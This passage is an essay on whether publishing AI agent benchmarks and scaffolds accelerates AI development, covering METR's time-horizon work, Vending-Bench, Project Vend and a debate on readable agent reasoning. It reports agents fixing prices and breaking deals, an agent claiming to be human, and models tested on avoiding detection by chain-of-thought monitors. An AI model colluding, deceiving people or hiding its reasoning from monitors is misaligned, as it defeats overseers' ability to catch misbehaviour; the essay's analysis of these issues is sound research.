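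The second claim comes from METR's 2024 experiments, which used 195 fairly easy tasks in areas such as programming, system administration and question answering. METR first ran several versions of GPT-4 in the same basic scaffold. The version OpenAI hadn't yet trained to follow instructions succeeded on about 5% of the tasks and the June 2023 version on about 30%, a gain METR puts at 26 percentage points. METR then kept the June model and gave the scaffold better prompts, more tools and the model that rated actions. This raised the score to about 38%, but the 8-point gain wasn't statistically significant.

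So OpenAI's training added about three times as much as METR's scaffolding. The six months, however, are the participant's interpretation, since METR never converted its gain into time. The comparison also slightly overstates the gain from OpenAI's training, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. On the other hand, METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service, and it thought full access to the weights might allow much larger gains.

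METR also found that two popular open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with the LangChain toolkit, did noticeably worse than its own basic agent running the same model. An evaluator using either one would have underestimated GPT-4. This supports the first half of Alfour's dilemma, but the remedy here was a simpler scaffold, which gives developers nothing new.

Expectations were higher in 2023. That year, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, by Davidson and colleagues, reported that some ways of improving models after their main training gave gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute, at less than 1% of the cost. Developers have since trained their models to work as agents, which leaves less for a scaffold to do. The SWE-agent team, which overlaps with the SWE-bench team, now considers many of the special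 tools it built in 2024 unnecessary.

By September 2026, Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks, had measured Claude Opus 5 at 97% on SWE-bench Verified with mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold. The score is a poor measure of skill because the test contains faulty and memorised problems, but it does show that a high score doesn't require an elaborate scaffold.

### Commercial scaffolds and longer tasks

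METR has since compared its scaffolds with the ones Alfour had in mind. It had already measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a plain loop of actions and results, and of GPT-5 in Triframe. For *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), METR added runs of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and of GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, then resampled the results many times to see whether the differences were more than luck. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

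The commercial agents failed in ways that suggest they expect a person to be present. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering to do more work, though no user was present. One task limited how many times the agent could query an unknown function, and in several runs Claude Code used most of its queries in an automated script that didn't print the answers.

The test may still have been unfair to the commercial scaffolds. METR thinks small changes, such as a prompt not to give up early, could make them moderately better. It also thinks GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for coding, might suit Codex better than GPT-5 does. The researcher also checked whether Claude Code had too few tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), but giving it four times as many barely changed the time horizon.

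A 2026 essay, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, objects that METR doesn't test models in Claude Code or Codex, and so misses much of the recent improvement in what people can do with AI. A reply in the comments on METR's behalf pointed out that METR had tested both. The objection still has some force, because people mostly use these tools while checking and correcting the work, while METR's tasks have the agent work alone. A scaffold could make a programmer much more productive without lengthening the tasks an agent can finish by itself.

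Gundlach, Brown and colleagues find much larger effects when they take cost into account. They used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many models in more than one scaffold and records accuracy and cost. In the most extreme cases, a scaffold written for a particular benchmark matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the cost. Across 18 models, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in performance at a given cost than the choice of model did.

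Their results are compatible with METR's. METR measured how long a task an agent could complete within a generous budget, so its results wouldn't show whether a scaffold achieved the same success more cheaply. Their baseline was also a single general scaffold, and some of the specialised ones may work only on the tests they were written for. The effects also varied by model. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web research and other tools, the same change of scaffold helped some models and hurt others. An evaluator who tests every model in one scaffold may therefore rank them wrongly.

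The least settled cases are open-ended tasks whose success is hard to check. In June 2026, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find a prompt that would make another model write poems a hidden AI judge liked, and gave it a limited number of the judge's ratings. They roughly doubled its score with two changes. First, they told the agent that near-perfect scores were possible and gave it general advice on how to search. Second, whenever it tried to submit, they replaced it with a fresh copy that could read its notes. With GPT-5.5, telling the agent that near-perfect scores were possible was enough to raise the result from 0.133 to 0.412 on the researchers' scale.

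That is a big gain from very little work. Part of it came from the researchers knowing that high scores were possible, which someone with a real problem often wouldn't know. Still, the agents were giving up too early, and simply telling them to work harder didn't fix this. In 13 of 15 such runs at the largest budget, the agent claimed it had run out of useful ideas, and on average these runs had more than half their ratings left.

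The participants in the 2025 thread disagreed about whether something similar was holding back the AI Village. One participant saw such errors much less often in Claude Code, and so thought that most of the agents' lapses in the Village came from too little elicitation. Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion about Project Vend, in which a Claude agent ran a small shop, and blamed many of the agent's mistakes on missing tools and prompts. Another participant replied that models are worse at using a graphical screen than at writing code, so more errors in the Village don't show that its scaffold is to blame. The Village team informally tried a scaffold based on Claude Code and it made no major difference, which supports the second view. But neither scaffold could supply training, and in 2025 developers trained their models much less for running a shop or a fundraiser than for coding.

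Evaluators struggle to find out what that kind of training would do, because it usually requires a developer's weights and computing power. The participant who doubted that scaffolds add much was more worried about this gap in what evaluators can test, and considered reasoning models evidence that the gap had existed before. Even with an excellent scaffold, evaluators can miss a capability that depends on such training.

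Alfour's dilemma looks weak for coding. An evaluator can use an agent that companies already sell or give away, measure most of what it adds to the model, and publish nothing that competitors lack. For fundraising, running a shop and other long, messy projects, there may be no good agent available. An evaluator may then badly underestimate the model unless they build one, and by building it they could be the first to show how to do it.

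### Private elicitation

Evaluators can build the strongest agent possible, keep it private and publish only what it achieved. This removes most of the direct help to competitors, who learn that a model can do something, which may encourage them to try, but still have to work out how.

The model's developer may learn more. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a nondisclosure agreement and estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the report. Such an agreement can give an evaluator information it would otherwise lack. It also brings the evaluator's staff into regular contact with the people best placed to use a better scaffold, who could learn about it unless the evaluator keeps its methods from them too.

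Secrecy also worsens the first half of the dilemma. If a private evaluator reports that its best agent failed, outsiders can't check whether the agent was any good. A high score is easier to believe, especially if the evaluator publishes what the agent produced. Private elicitation is therefore better for proving that a model can do something than for reassuring people that it can't.

### The Princeton and Carnegie Mellon grants

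The dispute over two of Open Philanthropy's grants raises the same problem for funders. Under its call for agent benchmarks, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,045,620 for a project led by Karthik Narasimhan at Princeton University to develop a software engineering test for agents. It recommended another $547,452 for Graham Neubig's project at Carnegie Mellon, which it described as a benchmark of web-based tasks in the work of software engineers, managers and accountants. Together the grants were about 6% of the $25 million that Open Philanthropy paid out.

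The forum critic of the Carnegie Mellon grant objected to both Narasimhan and Neubig because the two professors also worked on making agents better. Narasimhan described his goal as building intelligent agents that learn from experience. Neubig's company, All Hands AI, was developing the agent OpenDevin, which it later renamed OpenHands.

Max Nadeau of Open Philanthropy, the funder, said in a webinar about the call that people who build a benchmark would often put some effort into an agent that shows what existing models can do. But he expected them to spend most of their effort on measuring performance rather than raising it.

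A commenter replied to the critic that the label "advancing capabilities" was too crude to settle anything, since some capabilities work may be very good and some very bad. They wrote that funding a group's harmless project could subsidise its harmful work or draw its attention away from that work. The commenter also thought that funders can check whether they got a decent benchmark more easily than they can check most research. They were still mildly sceptical of the grants, mainly because they suspected that most such benchmarks are underwhelming.

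The work that best matches the Carnegie Mellon grant is *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that Neubig co-authored. It simulates a small software company with its own code repository, shared files, project planner and chat system. An agent has to complete 175 tasks, some of which require asking colleagues, played by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for information.

Each task has checkpoints worth a certain number of points. The score for a task is

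S = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × F

Here *F* is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. An agent that earns three of four points gets 0.375, and one that earns all four gets 1. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3% on average. It must have earned an average of about 48% of the available points, so it often got part of the way through tasks it couldn't finish.

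Xu and colleagues ran all 12 models they tested in OpenHands. This fits Nadeau's description fairly well, because they used an existing agent and put their effort into the simulated company and its grading programs. But the critic also has a point, because the study produced a detailed record of OpenHands' failures that its developers could use. They would presumably have tested OpenHands anyway, so it's hard to say how much the benchmark helped.

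The larger problem may be the simulated company itself, which the group released in full. It resets to the same state for every run, most of its graders are short programs, and it gives partial credit, so a developer could easily train an agent on it.

The results of the Princeton grant are harder to trace. The SWE-bench team, which includes Narasimhan, thanks Open Philanthropy, OpenAI, Anthropic, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others for their support, but doesn't say which funder paid for what. Since 2024 the team has released several benchmarks, including one of bug reports with images and one in which models write whole programs from scratch.

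The team has also released agents. SWE-agent came out in March 2024, only four months after the funder opened its call, so the grant may not have contributed to it. The team claims that SWE-agent "jump-started the development of AI agents in 2024", and lists Meta and Nvidia among the users of its small successor, mini-SWE-agent. The team may be exaggerating, but if the claim is even partly true, a group that built a leading test of coding agents also sped up their development.

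*SWE-smith* (2025) is an even clearer case of building. It describes a way to produce software tasks for training, which the team used to make 50,000 tasks from 128 code repositories. The team then trained a model that solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Whether or not the funder paid for any of this, the work came from the same group it was supporting to measure agents. A grant agreement could limit how a team spends the money much more easily than how it uses its expertise.

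The SWE-bench team has also shown how to measure agents without building better ones. It tests every model in the same mini-SWE-agent setup and makes general repairs, but says it doesn't tune the agent to get higher scores. This allows a fair comparison of models and gives developers little new. But it can't show the most a model can do, so it isn't enough on its own to establish that a model is safe.

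### What to publish about an agent

In 2023, ARC Evals, METR's predecessor, withheld its agents' designs and the transcripts of their runs. A forum commenter later suggested, as a compromise, that benchmark builders publish the test but not a state-of-the-art agent. Developers could then evaluate their models, and other researchers could build new tests or train agents to refuse dangerous actions, but the release would not give anyone a better agent.

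In its 2024 experiments, METR similarly linked to the code of its two simplest scaffolds but only briefly described the two stronger ones. It now shares more about its measurements. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* links to the analysis code and raw data, and METR has described Triframe's structure in enough detail for a competent programmer to build something like it.

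For coding tests, the commenter's compromise may withhold the wrong thing, because developers can train on the published tasks, while a slightly better scaffold often adds a few points and soon goes out of date. Withholding the agent makes more sense for long, open-ended tasks, where a good design could be new and add a lot. Gundlach and colleagues go further and suggest that securing scaffolds may be as important as securing models. They note that the scaffold behind Claude Code leaked by accident in March 2026. How much such a leak helps others depends on how well the scaffold works with models it wasn't designed for.

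Transcripts are useful because a score alone doesn't show why an agent failed. When METR's researcher read through runs in which Claude Code or Codex had done much worse than METR's own scaffolds, some of the failures were errors in the scoring code, which had rejected correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks. The researcher rescored those runs. An evaluator could publish transcripts of runs in a plain, widely available scaffold and share those of its strongest agent only with reviewers who agree to keep them private. Outsiders could then catch such errors without getting the best agent's methods.

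## How public results attract money and competition

Publishing a test result may speed up AI development even if the evaluator keeps its tasks and best agent private. Investors may learn that some use of agents is closer than they thought. Developers may compete for the top score. Others may copy a popular demonstration without sharing its makers' concern about risk.

None of this automatically speeds up AI progress. For investment to do so, public results have to teach investors something they didn't already know from using the products, and lead them to invest more or sooner. The money also has to relieve a real shortage, and it does little if chips or electricity are holding a developer back. Competition for a score matters if it draws effort away from work that would have advanced AI less. A copied demonstration matters if the copier improves the agents or brings in new money, so just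 running existing models in a copy of the AI Village adds very little.

### The time-horizon chart

METR's time-horizon chart, which shows how long a task each new model can complete half the time, has reached far more people outside AI safety than most evaluations have. A host of Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, told METR's Joel Becker that the chart was probably the most quoted one in the investment decks he sees. The journalist Derek Thompson, in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood* (2026), calls METR's analysis "load-bearing" for people who predict that AI is about to take off.

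Sequoia Capital's *2026: This is AGI* shows how investors use METR's results. The venture capital firm tells startup founders that if there is one exponential curve to bet on, it's the performance of agents on long tasks. It starts with agents that can work reliably for about 30 minutes and assumes that this time doubles about every seven months, a rate it takes from METR. It therefore expects agents to handle tasks that take an expert a day by 2028, a year by 2034 and a century by 2037. It also asks founders whether they are "obsessively improving" their scaffolds.

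The dates depend heavily on which trend is used. Going from 30 minutes to eight hours takes four doublings, or 28 months at Sequoia's rate. In the podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026), METR's David Rein guessed, with very low confidence, that the doubling time is now about four months. That would cut the 28 months to 16.

METR has tried to stop people from reading this much into the chart. Its *Time horizon limitations* (2026), written by one of the chart's main authors, calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught". All of METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months involve working with others. The estimates are also imprecise. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work.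 They are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an agent to look at a screen, and about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Sequoia's main example is an agent that finds a job candidate by searching LinkedIn, YouTube and Twitter, which is very different from METR's software tasks.

Two months later, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explained that fixing a statistical mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

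Far fewer people seem to see the corrections. According to Latent Space, the chart got millions of impressions on social media, while METR's clarifications got 69,000 views. Gary Marcus complained in *The latest AI scaling graph* that posts about the original paper applied its results to tasks in general, which the paper did not do.

Less impressive results may also spread less. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, those most like real work. The article argues that the benchmark would have had less impact if METR had publicised that result instead. METR also ran a trial in which AI tools slowed open-source developers down, by about 20% on average according to Rein. An investor who has seen only the chart therefore has a more favourable view of AI capabilities than METR's work as a whole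 supports.

### Citing the chart and acting on it

Investments made because of the chart are much harder to find. People who put it in a pitch deck already want the money and are looking for arguments. Sequoia had published an essay on reasoning models the year before it claimed that AGI had arrived. It bases that claim mainly on Claude Code and other coding agents, which it thinks crossed a threshold in the preceding few weeks. Without METR's work, the essay making the AGI claim would lose its dates, but its advice to founders could stay the same.

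The release of Claude Opus 4.5 suggests how much warning METR's chart gives. METR added the model on 19 December 2025. A Latent Space host said METR was the first to show how large the improvement was, and that people then discovered it for themselves over the holidays. He now hears from serious people who want their organisations to stop writing code by hand, and Becker has watched some very talented engineers make nearly the same switch. These people apparently changed what they were doing because they had used the model, not because of the chart. If the host is right about the timing, METR gave attentive investors a head start of a few weeks.

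The chart may have had more influence within AI safety. According to *How to game the METR plot*, people in the field make "huge updates" to their forecasts and research priorities because of the chart, although the progress it showed in 2025 rests on only 14 tasks. The essay relies partly on anecdotes, so this isn't strong evidence either.

Better evidence would be an investment memo that cited a METR result as a reason to spend more, or a fund that changed its plans after a new result on a model it hadn't yet tried. Investors who can already use a model have less to learn from METR, but they may still want an independent test to show whether the developer's claims are exaggerated. Becker is sceptical of companies' reports that an agent worked for 30 hours, because the companies seldom establish how good the work was or whether the agent could repeat it.

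### Scores at model launches

Developers use scores in their marketing. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) describes a livestream in which Elon Musk's company used benchmark results to promote its new model, amid a race to meet investors' "wild expectations". The demonstrations included Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' vending machine simulation, in which Grok 4 ended with twice its rivals' net worth, according to R&D World. Musk joked that with a million vending machines the company could make $4.7 billion a year and pay for its GPUs. R&D World credited the test to "Handle Labs" rather than Andon Labs, so the evaluator got little recognition for its work, let alone its interest in safety.

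Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* cites Gemini 3's first place on Vending-Bench 2 as evidence that the model plans better over long periods. Google says the model can therefore help people book local services and organise their inboxes. VentureBeat's *Google unveils Gemini 3* gives the model's result as $5,478, against $574 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the agent manages stock, prices and suppliers for a simulated year, and that the score is the average of five runs. The benchmark is a serious test of whether an agent can stay on track, but it doesn't test whether the agent can organise a person's inbox.

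Google's post cites 12 tests, so Google would still have had 11 to advertise if Andon Labs had never built Vending-Bench 2. Companies can also leave out tests on which they do badly. Both facts limit how much one more leaderboard can intensify the race. But Vending-Bench 2 was the only test Google cited for long-term planning, and a test matters more to the competition when few others measure an ability customers want.

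An evaluator's choice of tasks also affects how exciting the scores look. In The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, another interview transcript, Barnes argues that if a benchmark is made of tasks current models happen to fail, its scores are likely to surge massively later. Developers make training data for it, and the tasks were unusually hard for the models, so some catching up is likely. She says METR designed the time horizon to avoid this. METR hasn't avoided it completely, since its January clarification says it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in a year or two.

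A score can also leave out the findings that matter most for safety. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a version in which three models ran competing machines and could email each other under pseudonyms. They began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. A developer could advertise that balance without mentioning the price-fixing. Evaluators could make this harder by including misconduct in the headline score.

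### Project Vend

Developers also stage their own demonstrations. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (June 2025) describes an experiment with Andon Labs in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment, but the agent had to manage the stock, set prices and avoid bankruptcy.

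The agent lost money. By Anthropic's later account, it also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and employees goaded it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss. For a second phase, Anthropic used a newer model and added another agent, "Seymour Cash", as chief executive. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, and that the business became profitable, though the agents still had deep flaws.

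A commenter on *My pitch for the AI Village* predicted that once agents were good, companies would be "falling over themselves" to demonstrate them, and the Village would be obsolete, at least for raising awareness. With Project Vend, Anthropic showed an agent running a small business before the agent was good at it. Interested investors and competitors could have learned about this from Anthropic, whether or not the Village existed. The project also let Anthropic study the failures, change the setup and try again.

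### "Plenty of hype already"

In his pitch for the Village, Kokotajlo wasn't too worried about adding to hype, because "AI companies have plenty of hype already". He thought the benefits of public awareness outweighed whatever hype the Village would add. Gabriel Alfour quoted this, along with Kokotajlo's remark that $4 million would be "just a couple percent" of safety spending, and replied that this is how "we die by a thousand cuts". In his view, a community loses its focus if it keeps approving side projects because each one is small.

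If each of 100 projects raised investment in agents by 0.1%, together they would raise it by about 10%, though none of the people running them would notice their own contribution. But the benefits can add up too. Alfour's argument is strongest if the benefits run out sooner than the harms, for example if the public learns most of what it will from the first few demonstrations while investors keep responding to new ones. Alfour thinks the public benefit is small, since people can already watch ChatGPT and Midjourney improve from year to year.

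If there is so much AI news that the Village can't add to the hype, as Kokotajlo replied, it may not add much to public awareness either. To raise awareness without adding to the hype, it has to reach people that the companies' publicity misses, or show people things the companies leave out. Kokotajlo has some evidence that it does, since a member of the Village team told him that people with no affinity for AI mostly say the Village finally makes AI feel real. Alfour suggested asking campaign groups how much money or time they would give for a fun agent demonstration, which would be a better check than the team's own impression.

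Another commenter worried that a successful Village would inspire copies made with no concern for safety, but named no existing copy. Kokotajlo's fictional account of the Village's future includes several rival Villages, backed by different groups, by early 2027. He thinks the real Village's team is doing it wrong if the agents are doing something a startup could easily have used as a demo. He would rather see the agents make difficult ethical decisions or try to forecast the future.

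A test that can show how agents misbehave may also attract investors. One commenter suggested telling the agents to make as much money as possible, because the charity goal was unusually kind and a selfish one might bring out worse behaviour. The team liked the idea and had nearly used it as the first goal, but the agents had no bank accounts. An agent that makes money would also be a very attractive demonstration for investors.

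### Small budgets and large effects

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, much of it for AI. Grants for agent benchmarks were far smaller, at around a million dollars each. Open Philanthropy's benchmark grants totaled $25 million, which the four companies would spend in about 18 minutes at their planned rate.

So the grants can't matter much as money, but they pay for information, which costs the same to produce whether one investor acts on it or a thousand do. Rein estimated that METR spent between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars paying people to time themselves on its main set of tasks, though creating the tasks cost more. Millions of people may have seen the resulting chart. If a published result brought the four companies' spending forward by a day, it would move about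 $2 billion, or 2,000 times a million-dollar grant. There is no evidence that any result has done this. The calculation shows only that an evaluator's budget is a poor guide to its effect, good or bad.

Rein also sees the time-horizon trend as something like an economic trend, driven by competing companies that keep adding resources. If he's right, a chart that attracted investment could help sustain the trend it shows. He thinks the trend could slow if companies can no longer afford ever larger data centres.

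### When agents fail in public

Some results might lower expectations instead. In the Village's early months, o3 hallucinated that it had won a leadership election without checking the results, and Gemini posted its Twitter password on Twitter and got banned. One commenter on Kokotajlo's pitch thought failures like these might convince people that agents are "crappy and therefore harmless", since many people see only what agents can do now and don't extrapolate. Another commenter, after watching the Village for months, came to think it was less beneficial because the agents were so lovable that viewers ended up rooting for them.

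Project Vend got a similar reception in some of the press. Anthropic stressed how close its AI shopkeeper had come to success, but Noor Al-Sibai, in Futurism, found the results "nothing short of hilarious" and thought they showed how bad AI is at managing things in the real world.

Sequoia's essay acknowledges that agents hallucinate, lose track of what they are doing and confidently go the wrong way, but calls these failures "increasingly fixable". A founder may also see a list of things to fix in failures that a casual viewer finds funny. In that case, the failures would reassure the public without discouraging investment, which is bad for anyone who wants more caution. If investors instead reacted like Al-Sibai, public failures would slow AI down a little.

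One reply to the disappointed viewer was that if the Village makes people expect slower progress, that expectation may be correct and useful. This is true only if the Village doesn't make the agents look less capable than they are. Evaluators could reduce the snapshot problem by showing old and new models working on the same goal side by side.

### Publishing only the best result

In 2023, a participant in a forum discussion about ARC Evals, METR's predecessor, worried that developers would compete to do best on its tests. The participant suggested publishing, for each task, only the best performance by any model. The public would then know what AI can do, but developers couldn't use the results to claim first place. ARC Evals replied that it already did something similar by publishing only the number of agents that had completed each task.

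An invented example with three models shows what each method reveals:

| Task | Model A | Model B | Model C | Best result only | Number that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | 3 |
| 2 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | 1 |
| 3 | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | 1 |
| 4 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | 0 |

Someone who sees only the last two columns can't tell that B did worst, and may conclude that a single model can do three of the four tasks, when none can do more than two. This exaggeration gets worse as evaluators test more models. If ten models each have an independent 10% chance of passing a task, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes.

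When model names are withheld, readers also can no longer tell which model needs safeguards or check a developer's claims about its own model. They could still follow overall progress if the evaluator published the best results at regular intervals, but a jump just after a major release would reveal which developer was responsible. Withholding names also doesn't make the results less interesting to investors, who mostly want to know what the best agents can do.

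METR now publishes a time horizon for each public model once it has an estimate it considers reliable, so anyone can rank the models it has tested. METR also says it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. An evaluator that wants to discourage rankings without hiding the models' names could publish each result as a range and group models whose differences are too small to measure.

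## Whether faster progress in agents would be harmful

A published test can give developers something to train on, a better scaffold to copy or a reason to spend more. These effects count against testing only if it's bad for agents to improve sooner. In 2023 Paul Christiano argued that faster progress in agents is roughly neutral and might be good. He thought agents that work in readable steps are safer than other AI systems of the same ability. He also thought that progress on agents now would leave fewer easy improvements that could be made suddenly later.

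### Agents that work in readable steps

Christiano had in mind programs like AutoGPT, which had a language model pursue a goal through a series of written steps that a person could read. The alternative was to get the same ability from a larger model that does more of the work internally, where nobody can follow it.

AutoGPT picks steps that a person would rate highly, because its model has learned from human writing what people would do. Nobody has to give it a score to maximise, so it has no score to cheat on. Good scaffolds also let people reach a given level of ability with a weaker model. Christiano thought this reduced the chance of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while it has other aims. Splitting a task into parts also gives people more places to check the work and step in.

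All of this assumes a fixed level of ability. But better agents also attract money, some of which pays for larger models, leaving less time to prepare. Christiano acknowledged this drawback and guessed only tentatively that better agent design does more good than harm.

### Overhang and the payback fraction

In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. Christiano argued that if they spent only millions on agents, and agents turned out to matter, existing models could soon do far more with little extra work. He compared this unused ability, called an *overhang*, to dry tinder. Once agents became profitable, investment would surge and agents' abilities would jump. Earlier work on agents would use up some of the easy improvements while the stakes were still low.

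He guessed that if such work brought progress forward by one day, slower progress later would offset half a day of that. He was sympathetic to values from 0 to 0.9 for this share, called the payback fraction.

Suppose agents would become useful on day 1,000 and dangerous on day 2,000. Early work on scaffolds makes them useful 100 days sooner, on day 900. With a payback fraction of 0.5, slower progress later offsets 50 of those days, so agents become dangerous on day 1,950. People have 50 fewer days in total to prepare, but they have 1,050 days instead of 1,000 to study and regulate useful agents before they become dangerous.

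Whether that is a good trade depends on what the later days are worth. Let *c* be the payback fraction and *v* the value of a later day, measured in present days. The net effect of one day of acceleration is

N = c × v − 1

The trade breaks even when *v* is 1/*c*. With a payback fraction of 0.5, a later day has to be worth two present ones.

| Payback fraction | Value of a later day needed to break even | Net effect if a later day is worth 2 | Net effect if a later day is worth 4 |
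|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never breaks even | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | 4 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | About 1.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

For technical research on AI risk, Christiano guessed that a day with very powerful AI systems is worth about two ordinary days, and often much more. More people will be working on the problem by then, and they can study failures in systems similar to the ones they fear. For policy, he thought a day in 2023 was worth far more than two days a few years earlier, and he expected several more doublings. Three doublings would make a later day worth eight present days, for a net gain of three. On his numbers, technical research roughly breaks even and policy gains a lot.

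Nobody has measured *c* or *v*, though. If the payback fraction is 0.25 and the value of a later day is 2, the result is a loss of half a day, and nothing in Christiano's argument rules those values out.

He still strongly discouraged people from speeding up agents to make AI safer, because developers were already looking for the same improvements and a safety researcher would add little. He thought that speeding up AI in general had become harmful in expectation, with a tentative exception for agents because people had invested so little in them and could read their steps. If people had somehow built GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, he thought, the world would be safer, because further scaling would soon have become prohibitively expensive. But by 2023 society was working much harder to adapt to the AI it had, and developers were set to scale up enormously within years.

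One commenter noted that you can reject this argument and still want evaluators to publish, because knowledge of capabilities is useful in itself. Christiano agreed, and thought this benefit far outweighed any harm from acceleration.

### Habryka's objection

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, also thought that sharing information about capabilities was probably good. But he doubted that developers would keep building the kind of agent Christiano described. He wrote that AutoGPT didn't really work and that splitting a task into readable subtasks helped with almost nothing.

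Habryka expected developers to train agents end to end, by putting a model in a complicated, game-like environment, letting it attempt long tasks and rewarding whatever succeeded. A model trained this way can learn any method that earns the reward, including planning that nobody can read. He thought this was "among the worst ways AI could develop" for anyone trying to align it. He also predicted that as models improved, their written reasoning would become a less faithful record of how they reached their answers.

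Christiano offered to bet on some of this. He expected growing gaps between what models can do when they answer immediately, when they reason in writing, and when they use tools. He guessed that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference, probably smaller than the difference made by reinforcement learning from human feedback. He also expected even models trained this way to break tasks into steps that at least look human.

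### How developers trained their agents

Habryka was right about the training. In Pachocki (2026), *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist recalls that at about the time of this exchange, the company was getting the first results that convinced it that it could scale up the training of reasoning models. These models use reinforcement learning to form their own *chain of thought*, the working that a model writes out before it answers. Three years later, OpenAI's launch page for its flagship model, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed the model's three foundations as pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment.

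In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its models after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the lack of change is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it tested on little text. But the finding fits Kourabi and Patel's account, in which OpenAI made 18 months of progress on a single underlying model.

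So Christiano greatly underestimated this kind of training. He was more accurate about the importance of written reasoning, because reinforcement learning taught models to use it much more. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that even the best models can't solve a complex problem in one go, so they write down an intermediate result and read it back.

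For a time this gave safety researchers much of what Christiano had hoped for. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that monitoring a model's reasoning can catch misbehaviour far better than monitoring only its actions and outputs. The researchers followed large training runs for o3 and GPT-5.1 and concluded that reinforcement learning hadn't materially reduced monitorability. But on some tasks that needed little reasoning, the chain of thought got shorter and harder to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor".

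Today's agents are readable mainly because their models reason in words, and scaffolds have contributed little to this. Christiano had given a 50% chance that dividing work among separate calls to a model would help about as much as chain of thought, but elaborate scaffolds have usually added only a few points on coding tests. Developers can make agents less readable by changing how they train or build the models.

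### Reasoning that is getting harder to monitor

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better aligned overall, and the finding came largely from tests in which OpenAI had instructed it to avoid detection. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning was even harder to monitor, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year, monitoring models' reasoning will very probably no longer do the job it does now.

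Astra also has a new design. A standard model passes each token through its layers once, but in Astra, part of the network feeds its output back into itself several times before the model writes anything. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, explains that this design, called recurrent depth, saves computing power but leaves some of the reasoning out of the text. Before Astra, a commenter had called Habryka's prediction about written reasoning largely falsified, because ordinary models were bad at chaining even two or three steps without writing them down. The commenter made this conditional on developers keeping the same architecture.

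Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, said that the reports about Astra's design, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited its use of the technique to keep the reasoning legible. He expected monitoring to get harder, but for reasons that don't depend on the architecture. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't.

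Pachocki had previously endorsed a stricter standard. In July 2025, he was among about 40 researchers, from several rival companies and elsewhere, who called readable reasoning a new and fragile opportunity (TNW, 2026). They asked developers to weigh it alongside capability when deciding whether to train or release a model.

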